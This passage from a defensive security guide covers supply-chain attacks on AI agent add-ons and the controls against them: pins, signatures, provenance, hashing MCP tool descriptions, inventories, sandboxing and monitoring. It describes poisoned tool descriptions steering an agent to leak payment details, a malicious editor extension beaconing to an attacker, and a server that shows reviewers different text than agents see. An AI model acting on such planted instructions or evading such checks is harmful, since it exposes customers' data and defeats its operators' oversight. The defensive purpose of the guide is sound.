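| AIR's skill | No, its files never changed | No, AIR was the publisher | Yes, unless a reviewer had approved AIR's address | No |
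| Plugin4Shell | Yes | Only if the attacker could not sign the new code | Limits the damage | Unlikely |
| Cursor extension | Yes, with a hash from a trusted copy | Yes, if the editor checks Anthropic's signature | Keeps the stolen details from leaving | Yes |
| Hostile tracking server | No, the code is remote | No | No, the data goes to an approved address | No |

A verified pin protects the shop only if the approved hash came from a trustworthy source. If the shop had first downloaded the Claude Code extension during those 11 hours and recorded its hash, the pin would have locked in the malicious copy. The hash should come from the original publisher through a separate channel, or from a copy the shop has already examined.

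Some plug-ins have no pin to verify. Red Hat warned in August that Claude Code's plug-in updates involved no version pin or hash check, so reinstalling a plug-in fetched whatever was on the default branch at the time. Marketplaces can add pins, as the Plugin4Shell case shows, but a team should not assume that a marketplace has done so.

Waiting a day before installing a new version is an easy control to add. It would have avoided both Cursor's malicious extension, which was available for about 11 hours, and Cline's unauthorised release, which was available for about eight. The wait works only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime, and it would not have stopped AIR's skill, whose files stayed the same.

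Waiting also delays security fixes. A one-day delay is usually acceptable, but pinned versions can stay in place for months because updating them takes work. The shop could have a program open a pull request for each new version after the one-day wait and run the shop's tests before a person approves the change. An urgent fix can skip the wait if a programmer has checked that it comes from the supplier.

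### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature lets a program check that the holder of a particular private key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. If Anthropic had signed its extension and Cursor's editor had required that signature, the 66 extra lines would have made the check fail. The marketplace's own signature is weaker protection, because an attacker who breaks into the marketplace may also be able to sign files.

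A signature does not show that the signed file is safe. AIR could have signed its own skill, and so could any developer who turns dishonest. The shop also needs to decide whose signature it will accept for each component. Otherwise, an attacker could replace Anthropic's extension with one validly signed by someone else.

Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, usually naming the source code and the build pipeline. It can expose a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password or token. It suits cases like Cline's unauthorised release. If users had required a record from Cline's own release pipeline, an attacker with only the publishing token could not have supplied one.

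Provenance would not help if an attacker tampered with the cache that Cline's release job loaded, because the real pipeline could then build a harmful package with an accurate provenance record. Developers still have to protect the pipeline and review the code.

The shop can't learn much about a remote MCP server from either method. An encrypted connection can confirm that the agent has reached the delivery-data company's address, but the shop cannot check which code is running there. If the supplier offers a version of its service that it promises not to change, the shop has to trust that promise.

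### Checking a tool whenever it changes

The shop can pin a remote server's descriptions even though it cannot pin the code. When a reviewer approves the tracking server, the application stores a hash of each tool's name, description and schema, and it recalculates the hashes whenever it connects. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no model calls.

Checking a tool's description in the application is much safer than relying on a daily check in the pipeline, because the application checks the text that the agent is about to read. Suppose an attacker changes a description for 11 hours, which is how long the malicious extension for Cursor was available. A check at a random time each day would have about a 46% chance of falling within those hours, or about 4% if the change lasted only one hour. A hostile server could also send the old description to the pipeline and the new one to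 customers' agents.

If the hashes differ, the application can turn the tool off and open a pull request with the new description. A reviewer reads the change while the pipeline reruns the hostile-tool tests and the legitimate requests. The shop can afford its $40 release check each time unless the supplier edits its descriptions constantly.

Most edits will be harmless, since the Model Context Protocol specification allows tool lists to change and suppliers have good reason to improve their descriptions. If every edit blocks a tool until someone approves it, a spelling correction on a Friday evening could leave customers without parcel tracking all weekend. The shop can reduce this problem by giving the model the old, approved description in the meantime. The tool will keep working if its inputs have not changed, and the agent will not read the new description until a person approves it.

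None of this detects a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description. Tool results cannot be checked against approved hashes either, because every parcel's record is different, but the application can check their form. It might accept only a date, a location and one of six delivery statuses, and discard everything else. A hostile server would then have little room to insert instructions, although it could still report a delivered parcel as lost.

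### An inventory of components

An inventory, a list of the third-party components an organisation uses, lets the shop respond quickly to news of a compromise. On 29 October, for example, the shop would have needed to find out which programmers had installed the Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace that day. A list based only on the support agent's repository would have missed all of those installations, so the inventory has to cover programmers' computers and runners too.

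The Hacker News notes that people have installed most agent add-ons without any review, and advises organisations to begin by finding out what is already running. For each component, the shop could record:

- its exact version and hash, or its address if it is a remote server
- the publisher and the place from which the shop downloaded it
- the outside addresses it contacts and the credentials it can use
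- the dates on which the shop installed and removed it

The dates matter because warnings change as investigators learn more. The first reports of the Cursor attack named version 2.1.313 of the extension. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) reports that by 1 November, Cursor's notice also listed version 2.1.312. A team that had recorded only its current versions could not have checked whether it had used 2.1.312 a few days earlier.

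One inventory entry can also stand for several components. Red Hat describes how a skill can run a command that calls a script, which then connects to an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the original installation. The inventory should list each of these components. The page that AIR's skill relied on would belong there too, since it determined what the skill did.

An inventory prevents nothing by itself, and it goes out of date if people maintain it by hand. A team can generate it from lock files and installation records, then compare it with the programs and connections found by monitoring. Nobody has reviewed a component that appears only in the monitoring records.

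### Permissions and isolation

The Cursor attack shows how ordinary permissions limit damage. On most computers, the extension could not turn on remote access because it lacked administrator rights. Programmers who had started Cursor as administrators lost that protection. Limiting what an agent's tools can do likewise limits what an attacker gains by taking one over.

For the tracking server, the shop can restrict what it sends as well as what it accepts back. The tool needs only a parcel number, so the application can reject any call that contains anything other than one parcel number from the current customer's orders. A poisoned tool description might still cause the model to include the customer's payment details, but the application would block the call before it reached the server. This check works even if the shop doesn't know that the server has become malicious.

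Isolation limits what a tool or plug-in on a team's own machines can reach. Claude Code's plug-ins have no sandbox, according to Red Hat, but a team can create one by running the agent and its plug-ins in a container that holds no personal files, uses short-lived credentials and can connect only to approved network addresses.

That list would have blocked AIR's skill when the agent tried to open the setup page. But a list of addresses cannot separate good uses of an approved service from bad ones. If the agent may contact GitHub, an attacker can try to get it to publish secrets there, as researchers did with several agents on runners. If it may send e-mail, an attacker can plant an instruction to misuse that permission. These channels need their own rules, such as the limit on whom the support agent can e-mail.

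Isolation also makes some tools less useful. A coding agent that cannot download new packages may be unable to finish its work, and programmers may respond by approving every address it requests. A company can instead keep reviewed packages on an internal server and let the agent download only from there. A small company may not want to maintain such a server for its coding agents, but a support agent with three tools is easier to isolate because it needs very few addresses.

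### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can catch changes that occur after the last test, including those on a remote server. The shop can log each tool call, with the destination and type of data, and look for unusual patterns. If the tracking server starts requesting an e-mail address with each lookup, or the agent issues twice as many refunds as usual, someone should investigate.

Network records can reveal a compromised component even when the agent's replies look normal. The scripts in the altered Claude Code extension tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute. A monitoring program could flag such regular connections to an unfamiliar address without identifying the extension as malware. An attacker who connected only once a week, or sent data through a service the company already uses, would be harder to detect this way.

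The shop can leave a decoy credential on a runner or in a stored transcript and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the decoy, so false alarms should be rare. The attackers in the Cursor incident tried credentials they had found in old agent records, and a decoy among those credentials might have exposed the intrusion before the attackers reached the marketplace. But the alert would come only after someone had copied the records, and an attacker who never tried the decoy would not trigger it.

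Monitoring also needs someone who can act on an alert. Cline published a clean version hours after an outside firm noticed the unauthorised release. The shop should be able to turn off the tracking tool without waiting for a new release to go through the pipeline, and whoever is on duty should have permission to do it. While it is off, the support agent can still answer other questions and pass parcel enquiries to a person. The shop can then replace any credentials the tool could have used and check recent refunds before reconnecting it.
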